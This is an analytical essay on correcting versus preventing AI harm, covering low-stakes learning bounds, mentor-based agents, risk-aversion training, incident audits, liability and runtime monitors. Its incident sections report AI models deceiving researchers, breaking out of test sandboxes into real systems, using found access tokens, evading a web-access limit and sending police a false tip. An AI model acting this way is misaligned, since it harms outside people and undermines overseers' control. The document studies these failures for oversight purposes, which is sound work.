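In 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, set out the conditions under which correction by retraining would be enough. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This definition excludes situations in which an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

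In a low-stakes setting, where no single decision can do much harm, developers do not have to foresee every difficult case. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as they keep retraining it on the new inputs, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

Christiano's formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost, assuming ideal behaviour afterwards.
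- *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up.
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

The target is a total loss of at most O(ρ*k*√*T*) compared with an *aligned* model, one of similar ability that acts as people intend. The O means "up to a constant factor". If that constant is 1, ρ = $10, *k* = 100 and *T* = 1,000,000 decisions, the bound is 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, the total bound is $10 million, but the bound per decision falls to ten cents because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*.

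We can justify this target by comparing, at each decision, the value of what the system did with the value of what the aligned model would have done, assuming aligned behaviour from then on in both cases. These differences add up to exactly the total loss, since each decision starts from the situation the last one left behind. Training reduces the differences step by step. If the measure of error is *convex* (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads towards the lowest point), their sum stays within a constant multiple of √*T*, by a standard theorem.

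If one decision can instead cost up to $1 billion, the bound rises to $100 trillion, or $100 million per decision. In both examples *k*√*T* is 100,000, so the bound allows for 100,000 of the worst possible decisions. A business could survive 100,000 ten-dollar mistakes in a million decisions, but 100,000 billion-dollar mistakes would cost nearly as much as the world economy produces in a year. An agent could cause thousands of disasters and stay within the bound, so the bound offers no meaningful protection. Christiano considers it meaningful only when ρ*k*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. In the first example ρ*k* is $1,000, and in the second it is $100 billion.

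Even in the ten-dollar case, the bound is useful only after *k*² decisions, which here is 10,000. Up to that point, ρ*k*√*T* is no smaller than ρ*T*, the most that *T* decisions can cost.

The argument also needs a good objective. Nobody can calculate the true value of each output, partly because some consequences depend on facts that emerge years later, so Christiano settles for a system that does as well as the aligned model by its own best estimates. GPT-4o had a poor objective, and more training on the same mix of reward signals would probably have made it more sycophantic, even if each reply mattered little.

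The learning assumption is also weaker than it looks, because the error measure for a neural network is not convex and the theorem therefore doesn't apply. Christiano argues that if training fails to find the best possible network, this also handicaps the aligned model, and that the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He presents this as a heuristic argument that experiments could overturn.

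He proposed the low-stakes setting to study the problem of finding a good objective separately from the problem of avoiding catastrophes. He does not consider the setting safe. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, AI could still do enormous harm if people did not understand the steps. Raters might approve every step, and retraining would then reinforce the harmful behaviour.

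### Is RLHF correction or prevention?

Manheim and Homewood count RLHF as control in advance. A trained model may still be "capable" of a harmful output, they argue, but the training it received beforehand stops it from producing that output. In their view, a user who fine-tunes the model to remove this restraint is circumventing a control that was already there.

Christiano's bound, however, depends on developers finding errors in deployment and retraining on them. If they never retrained, *k* would be as large as *T*, and the bound would exceed the maximum possible loss from *T* decisions. Training before release may well prevent a harmful act, but the low-stakes argument does not guarantee that it will prevent any particular one.

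Both descriptions are accurate, since Manheim and Homewood describe how training affects a given output, while Christiano explains why one might trust the training over many outputs. When a harm can't be undone, developers need evidence before release of how likely the agent is to refuse the first time. Suppose the company's agent refuses to disclose account details in all 500 of its test cases. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it receives 1,000 such requests a day, and they resemble the tests, that allows up to six disclosures a day.

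Manheim and Homewood concede that control in advance can be harder to ensure than having a person approve each output. They add that control in advance may be the only practical choice when a system is too fast for people or employing them would cost too much.

### Why trial and error fails when some states are permanent

Learning theorists describe the same difficulty in terms of *traps*, states that an agent cannot leave and that ruin its later results. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions. In one environment, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each time, while action *b* moves the agent permanently to a state where it earns nothing. In a second environment, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to try one of the actions, and any rule that works in one environment fails in the other.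 If its first choice is wrong, it earns 0 over 1,000 rounds instead of 1,000, and it can do nothing with what it has learned.

Most guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that no traps exist, and others that someone resets the agent after each attempt. A subtler approach judges the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap then does perfectly, because no available action is any better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Kosoy adds that algorithms whose guarantees of this kind cover a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

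Christiano counts all the later losses that a decision causes, so a trap appears in his bound as a very large ρ.

### What asking for help can guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has a mentor. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts by itself or asks the mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each step carries some chance of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. This product can be low even when the average chance is high. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

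The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in an ever smaller share of steps.

To ask less often, the agent has to apply old advice to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice for one input remains nearly as good for a similar one, with a possible loss that grows at most in proportion to the difference between them. They prove that even then, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps has a regret that approaches 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't infer the correct action in one section from advice about another. The agent never asks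 in most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over many steps these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps a list of rules that the mentor might be following and gives more weight to those that match her answers. It occasionally asks her for help at random, which keeps its mistakes rare. It also asks when an input differs too much from every earlier input for which she chose the action the agent is about to take, which limits the harm from each remaining mistake.

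If *n* numbers describe each input, the regret shrinks roughly as *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup> and the number of questions grows roughly as *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps with *n* = 1 give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps. With *n* = 10, the regret is about 0.52 and the agent asks in about 72 per cent of steps. These are upper limits, so an actual agent might do better. But describing an email or a database takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem guarantees very little for such inputs within any realistic time.

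The guarantee is also limited by how good the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

Kosoy's agent relies on an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it lets the advisor decide. The agent can eventually outperform the advisor, who may choose the best action only rarely. But Kosoy's proof covers only a finite number of states, and in practice an agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues removed the restriction to finitely many states in 2025. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and is never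 reset. They prove that its average reward per step approaches its mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

In all these designs the agent learns from the mentor's answers, but the protection comes from asking before it acts, so asking is a blocking method. The agent needs to ask less often as it learns. The method also requires a mentor who understands the situation. Even a database administrator whose own commands never destroy data may no longer know which commands are safe if an agent has spent three weeks restructuring the database in ways she does not follow.

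*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) lets the agent abstain when there is no mentor. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar cases and learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. In practice, this helps only where doing nothing is safe, which is usually true when sending email but not when driving at speed.

### Agents that assume the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious because it is uncertain how the world works. The agent considers many possible models of the world and weighs them by how well they fit its experience. It keeps enough of the most probable models to cover a set share β of its belief, say 95 per cent, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It defers to a mentor if every plan might earn nothing, and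 sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

They prove that this agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it defers to the mentor less and less often. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the first deletion of a production database. The true model of the world has a possible twin that makes the same predictions until the deletion, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, both models fit the evidence equally well, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering the twin and avoids the deletion. The designers do not have to define the event or know that it would be bad, but a computer must be able to recognise it within certain limits of time and memory.

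The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least 1 − (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the agent's initial belief in the twin. If *w* is 0.001, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a negative number. Guaranteeing a probability of at least 99 per cent would require a β of 0.99999.

The guarantee no longer applies once an event has happened, so it would not prevent a second deletion. The agent also avoids harmless events that have never happened before. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal to approximate, because its calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

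*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to achieve a similar effect. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that it could also receive −*L*, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value of the best plan falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 999 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1, the mentor takes over when the agent predicts that even its best plan has at least a 0.2 per cent chance of leaving it at −999 permanently.

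The mentor has to know one safe action at that moment, not every dangerous one, which is easier than checking each action an agent proposes. The agent also hands over at random to learn from the mentor. It starts such a period with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup> at step *t*, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will not be the first to cause any event that a short enough program can detect. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, theirs is a mathematical ideal. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that no computer can run exactly.

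### Whether caution learned at low stakes carries over

No such proofs exist for language-model agents. Developers can safely train them only on decisions with small consequences, so they need the resulting caution to carry over to decisions with large ones. Whether it does is an experimental question, and the answer bears on the wider dispute about whether developers can get a critical first attempt right.

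Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that ordinary training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically increased risk aversion. A ten per cent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its willingness to take risks by two to eight per cent. They warn that such training can also discourage worthwhile risks.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested the jump in stakes directly in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They wanted it to act like an agent that values *x* dollars at −e<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>. Such an agent treats an even chance of $100 or nothing as worth about $38, so it prefers a sure $40 to the gamble but the gamble to a sure $5.

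They then offered the model imaginary prizes that were larger by dozens of orders of magnitude. One option, "Cooperate", gave a higher chance of a moderate prize, and another, "Rebel", gave a lower chance of a vast one. These options represent the choices of an AI with harmful goals, which can either work with people for payment or try to seize the world's resources.

| Training on small gambles | Share of "Cooperate" choices at astronomical stakes |
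|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Activation steering: adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation: training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning: training on worked examples of the target choice | 70% |
| Tie training: the same, but with some questions whose best options are equally good | 70% |

The improvement is large, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But even their best models chose "Rebel" about a third of the time. An agent with an independent 70 per cent chance of choosing safely each time would make ten safe choices in a row in only 3 per cent of cases. With a 99 per cent chance each time, it would do so in 90 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training is not yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe. They also trained a reward model,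 which ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 per cent of pairs, but recognising the better of two answers is easier than producing it.

Models trained to be cautious using one style of question may also learn the style. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by describing a cautious character in the first person, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four models to behave as if they were always given this description, using 960 open-ended situations and none of the benchmark's menus of options with numerical probabilities.

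On the benchmark, Google's two Gemma models followed the character almost as well after training as when it was in their instructions. The two Qwen models improved much less. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or by making the model act through a tool call. In the new formats, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice in 90 and 95 per cent of cases on average, against 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained on the benchmark's own questions. For the Gemma models, training on those questions worked as well as character training or better. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that carries over to new formats in one model will do so in another.

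When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu of options and let the models divide a budget freely, those trained on the benchmark's questions often answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. After character training, the larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question in a test with gambles close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, although none had been trained to do so.

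## Audits, incident reviews and liability

If training can't guarantee that an agent will be careful when it matters, someone has to check what the agent does. They can audit it before release or after it has acted, and what the audit can prevent depends on the decision it informs. An audit that can stop a release is a way of blocking harm to the agent's users. An audit of logs examines what the agent has already done, so it can lead only to repairs and lessons.

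Both kinds go through the same four steps.

| Step | Audit before release | Audit of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Choose the version of the agent, the tasks and the harms to test for | Choose the period, the records and the behaviour to look for |
| Evidence | Give the agent test tasks and record what it does | Read the records of what it did |
| Finding | Compare the results with a standard for release | Establish what happened, whom it affected and why |
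| Power to act | Someone can delay, restrict or cancel the release | Someone can repair damage, tell the people affected or change the system |

Even an excellent audit blocks nothing without the last step. Some reviews also inform two decisions. Suppose the company from the earlier examples lets its agent answer 1,000 customers for a month, then has someone read the logs before it decides whether to extend the service to all 50,000. The review can't prevent mistakes already made with the first 1,000 customers, but it can still prevent them for the other 49,000.

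### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to improve greatly on its predecessor, especially at tasks done without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

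OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, but this time it stopped the release because of the unfavourable result. In both cases the company ran the audit and decided how to act on it, so the protection depended on its willingness to give up a product it had already built.

Cancelling a release protects a model's future users, but not people the model can affect while its developer tests it or uses it internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore covers a review that takes place before the company's staff start using a model. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately.

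Tests of AI agents can also cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice in such tests but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

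### What a test before release cannot foresee

A fault that appears in nine of 43 runs is easy to find, because ten runs have about a 90 per cent chance of showing it at least once. If a fault appears in one run in 50,000, a test of 10,000 runs has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. An agent with that fault will make the mistake about 20 times in a million similar tasks. If the mistake is deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, even one occurrence is unacceptable.

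The agent's surroundings are also hard to test. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, had found a stray access token. A developer can test how a model behaves when it finds one, but can't test every combination of tokens, permissions and backups that customers will have. Customers may also connect new tools after the audit, so a favourable finding applies only to the version and conditions the auditors tested.

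A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment, along with sudden changes in ability as models grow and harmful behaviour that appears only in particular contexts. More test runs do little to solve these problems if they all share the features the model recognises, or if they leave out the contexts in which the harmful behaviour appears.

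### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests in response to an incident at OpenAI and published the review on 30 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company searched about 141,000 *transcripts*, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run, for cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest incident dated from April.

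The search had missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent to search quickly, and that this search overlooked some transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained an incident from January, about seven months earlier. In all four incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

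Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This result is only partly reassuring. A search that catches each incident with a probability of one half would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The people who designed the search already knew about the four incidents, which makes finding them again weaker evidence. Because Claude was reviewing Claude's work, the reviewer may also have misjudged some actions in the same way as the model that took them. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened, and that human reviewers also miss mistakes,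 sometimes because they do not understand the system well enough.

A review can also test explanations for an incident. After models attacked real systems, Anthropic tested whether they had done so only because they believed they were in a simulation. It altered a transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the setting was real. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so a clearer warning alone would probably not have prevented that incident. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could check and extend the analysis.

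### Anthropic's report of October 2026

On 9 October Anthropic published a second set of cases, which it considers much less severe than the break-ins. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Some of the details below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an account on a site that tracks AI incidents.

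- **Running commands on someone else's server.** Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used the script to copy its own code, found a flaw in that code and exploited the flaw to run commands on the server.
- **Submitting sensitive forms.** Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder. In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission.
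- **Reaching restricted data.** Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. While working on a researcher's statistics project, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the required fee.
- **Evading a limit on web access.** Claude used link-shortening services to get around restrictions in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

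Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. It briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the company's assessment of the harm. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

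The police case does not fit persistence, since nothing was in the model's way. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but a detective who read the tip could not have known that.

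The model submitted the form on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic says in its report that it informed the police on 8 October, while the police say they heard on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable".

The recovery window for a false tip may close as soon as an investigator acts on it, for instance by questioning an innocent person. That could happen within days, so a review after 72 days could hardly be relied on to prevent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. A safeguard at the receiving end, unrelated to Anthropic's review, kept the tip from investigators.

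### Disconnecting the evaluations

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Before, the company let these agents use real websites and looked for bad behaviour in the transcripts, which is a corrective method. Turning off access blocks harm to outside websites in advance, so an agent under evaluation can't submit a form to a police website even if nobody has thought to forbid it.

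The ban prevents evaluators from observing some behaviour that appears only on real websites. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. The ban also covers only evaluations, although some of the October cases came from ordinary internal use. Anthropic is moving the agents its staff use to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

Anthropic has built tools that blocked all of the described cases when it tested them. This check is necessary, but a tool designed after an incident should catch that incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tool will handle a new kind of mistake. Anthropic also acknowledges that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient, at least in the short term.

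### What review can still do after permanent harm

If the false tip had led detectives to question an innocent man and his neighbours had found out, a review could not have restored his reputation, but it could have reduced the risk to other people.

An incident review can make a repeat less likely, provided that someone changes the system. Anthropic used what it learned from reviewing its security tests to build a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the classifier blocks a suspect action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

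Disclosing an incident can also warn other developers. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and it found four of its own that it might otherwise have missed for longer. The warning is most useful if it includes the cause. An engineer can do little with a report that says only that an AI model sent a false tip. She can see what to change if the report also lists what the model's instructions did and did not forbid. Other developers can now check, for example, whether their test instructions forbid an agent to submit forms.

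People tend to take more care if they expect their work to be examined and to be held responsible for it. A manager who knows that investigators will ask why an agent had live internet access has a reason to ask the same question before a test starts. This incentive is weak if reviews are rare or have no consequences. One way to strengthen it is to make the firm pay for harm its agents cause.

### Liability compared with safety regulation

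Liability law requires whoever is legally responsible for a harm to compensate the victim. It is corrective, since a court orders payment after the harm, but it also deters harm in advance, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose, so liability can deter only the people who build it and decide what it may do.

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A regulator sets requirements and can enforce them even if nobody has been hurt. Shavell identified four considerations that determine which approach controls a risk better.

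The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A firm usually knows better than a regulator how dangerous its activity is and what each precaution would cost. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, while a poorly informed regulator may demand too much of one firm and too little of another. But a regulator can know more when understanding a risk takes special expertise or research that a single firm would not undertake. AI developers can read transcripts that regulators normally never see, but they may not know what is in them. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to discover its January incident.

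The choice between liability and regulation also depends on whether the injurer can pay. If the harm exceeds everything a firm owns, any further harm doesn't increase what the firm can lose in a lawsuit, which favours regulation.

Regulation also works better than liability when the injurer is likely to escape a lawsuit. Victims may not sue if each has lost only a little, if the harm appears years later or if they can't show who caused it. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, and they could hardly have traced it to an AI model themselves. Liability might discourage such disclosures, because a firm that searches its logs and publishes the results helps people sue it. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that problem if the penalty for concealment were larger than the likely damages.

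Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation. Courts and lawyers get involved only after someone is harmed and makes a claim, whereas a regulator has to inspect firms every year, including the many that will never have an accident. A single lawsuit can be expensive, though, so liability's advantage is greatest when accidents are rare.

### A $10 million firm and a $1 billion risk

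The second consideration is especially important for AI agents, because a small firm can run an agent capable of enormous damage. Suppose a firm worth $10 million uses an agent that has a one in 500 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year would halve that chance.

The safeguard costs $200,000 a year and cuts the expected harm from $2 million a year to $1 million. But the firm can lose only the $10 million it has, so its own expected loss falls by just $10,000 a year, from $20,000 to $10,000. If the firm considers only its own money, it will go without the safeguard. A firm worth $1 billion would save the full $1 million and would buy it.

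If victims win compensation in only half of such cases, the small firm's saving falls to $5,000. The calculation leaves out the firm's reputation, possible criminal penalties and its managers' consciences, all of which may lead it to take more care. It also leaves out the possibility that a large firm will place a dangerous activity in a small subsidiary to protect its other assets.

A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, helps slightly. If a court would regard the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it removes the firm's whole expected payment of $20,000, but that is still only a tenth of the safeguard's price.

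Insurance can narrow the gap. If an insurer covers the entire $1 billion and charges exactly the expected loss, the premium is $2 million a year without the safeguard and $1 million with it, so the firm has a good reason to spend $200,000 on the safeguard. If the firm can't afford even the lower premium, it has to give up the activity, which is sensible if the agent earns less than the $1 million of harm it is expected to cause each year.

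However, the firm would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying at least $1 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $20,000 or less. The law would have to make cover compulsory and require enough of it. With $100 million of cover, the insurer and the firm together have $110 million at stake, and the safeguard saves them $110,000 a year, which is still less than it costs. The insurer must also be able to check that the safeguard is in place before it can lower the premium in return. For new kinds of agent, insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a fair price.

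A regulator could require the safeguard if it knew that the safeguard existed and what it could achieve. Because regulators often lack this knowledge and firms often lack the money to pay for the harm, Shavell favoured using regulation and liability together. Regulation sets a minimum level of care even for firms with no assets to lose, and liability gives firms with more to lose a reason to exceed it. In a companion model published the same year, he found that the required minimum can be lower when both are used than under regulation alone, because liability also motivates firms to take care. He also argued that meeting the official standard should not exempt a firm from liability, because the firm would then have no reason to take precautions that the regulator had overlooked.

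## Monitoring that raises an alarm and monitoring that interrupts

Incident reviews and lawsuits begin after the harm has happened. A monitor can act earlier because it examines an agent's actions while the agent is still working. Whether that is early enough depends partly on the monitor's detector, which evaluates each action, and partly on what the detector's output can trigger.

Suppose the company's detector gives every tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The company can save the scores for someone to read on Friday, message an engineer whenever a score passes 80, or have the software hold any such call before it runs. All three options use the same detector, but only the hold can keep a customer's account details from leaving. The company can also set several thresholds, for example holding calls above 95, sending alerts above 80 and saving everything above 50 for Friday. A needless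 entry in Friday's review does much less harm than a needless hold, so the company can tolerate more needless entries.

### From the action to the response

An alarm that reaches a person passes through several stages, and most of them add delay. The times below are invented examples for an agent that sends one email every 30 seconds.

| Stage | What happens | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent emails a customer someone else's account details | – |
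| Log | The record waits for the server's next delivery to the monitor, every five minutes | 2 min 30 s on average |
| Score | The detector rates the record | 5 s |
| Alert | The alert system groups related alerts and messages the engineer on duty | 1 min |
| Attention | The engineer sees the message and leaves her other work | 10 min |
| Response | She reads the log, works out what happened and pauses the agent | 4 min |

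The engineer pauses the agent after 17 minutes and 35 seconds, by which time it has sent another 35 emails. Under the timing test, only 2 minutes and 35 seconds of that is detection delay, and the other 15 minutes are response time. A detector twice as fast would save less than three seconds. At night the engineer might not look for eight hours, and the agent would send nearly a thousand emails.

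The company could let the software pause the agent as soon as a high score arrives. That removes the 15-minute delay, but the agent still sends five more emails while the record waits for delivery. The detector can stop the first email only if it scores the call before the email program runs it. The agent then waits five seconds for each email, and if the score is high, the engineer can take her 14 minutes without anyone receiving the email.

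### What false alarms cost

| Use of the detector | Delay before anyone can act | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Review after the session | Hours to weeks | A reviewer spends a few minutes on a harmless record |
| Alert during the session | Minutes if someone is on duty, otherwise hours | Someone breaks off other work, while the agent carries on |
| Hold before the action | None for the suspect call, but every checked call waits for its score | Legitimate work stands still until a person or program clears it |

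Detectors differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise and in when they raise the true ones. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using records of coding agents that "go rogue", meaning they depart from their authorised task in a harmful way. It marked the step where each departure began. On 108 rogue runs and 108 matching harmless ones, it compared a set of 847 text-matching rules with GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that judged each proposed action in context.

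| | 847 rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue runs flagged | 86.1% | 95.4% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 77.8% | 5.6% |
| Flagged rogue runs in which the first alarm came at the first rogue step or up to three steps later | 23% | 89% |
| Alarms that would be real if 8.1% of runs were rogue | 9% | 60% |

The rules flagged most rogue runs, but their timing was no better than picking a step at random, which would score 24 per cent. On average they raised the alarm five steps too early, on harmless code. An engineer who responds to such an alarm finds nothing wrong and lets the agent continue towards the real violation.

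If 81 of 1,000 runs are rogue, the language model would raise 77 real alarms and 51 false ones, while the rules would raise 70 real alarms and 715 false ones. If each false alarm takes five minutes to clear, clearing them all would take about four hours for the language model and about 60 hours for the rules. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common rogue runs are. If only one run in 1,000 is rogue, about one in 60 of the language model's alarms is real.

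A three-step allowance is too generous when the first rogue step does permanent harm. But the language model usually raised the alarm at that step, so holding the action would often have worked. It was on time for every destructive action it detected but for only 78 per cent of the data leaks it detected, and nobody can reverse a leak. These figures come from about 18 runs per category. AI models wrote all the runs on request, so detectors may do worse on the messier records of real agents.

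A monitor can block an action without involving a person. Cursor reports that the classifier in its coding tool blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation, which often lets it find a safer way to continue.

### What a detector can see partway through

A detector that works during a run has less evidence than a reviewer who reads the finished record. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving detectors the first 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a run and asking whether the run would fail. Each detector's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

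No detector reached a score of 0.7 on 660 customer-service runs, even with the complete record. On 376 software runs, a simple model that used only the run's length and counts of events reached 0.794 after the first quarter. That score probably overstates what a live monitor could do, because failed software runs tended to be shorter and the length of the first quarter reveals the length of the whole run. The total length is unknown during a live run, so a monitor can't determine when a quarter of it has passed.

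Reviewers also struggle when they have the whole record. Zhao and colleagues gave models 126 failed runs and asked them to identify the decisive mistake in each. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 chose the same step as people in only 45 to 50 per cent of cases. The marking may explain part of this, since only one step was marked as correct for each run and it may be possible to rescue a run at several.

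### ReplayRCA: explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoided such labels by trying each diagnosis out. They published the work in October 2026. Their agents did simulated office work for an online retailer, such as paying compensation for late deliveries and handling product recalls. The tasks contained traps, for instance an outdated policy or a memo with a dull title that changed the promised delivery dates. After a failed run, the test had four steps:

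1. The diagnosing model read the record and chose one step and one replacement action.
2. The software restored the simulation to its exact state before that step and carried out the replacement.
3. The original agent continued alone to the end. It did this five times, because its choices vary.
4. As a placebo, the software restored the same state and replayed the agent's own action, again with five continuations.

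The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo, in percentage points. The placebo is needed because agents sometimes recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps with the agent's own action, 27.7 per cent succeeded.

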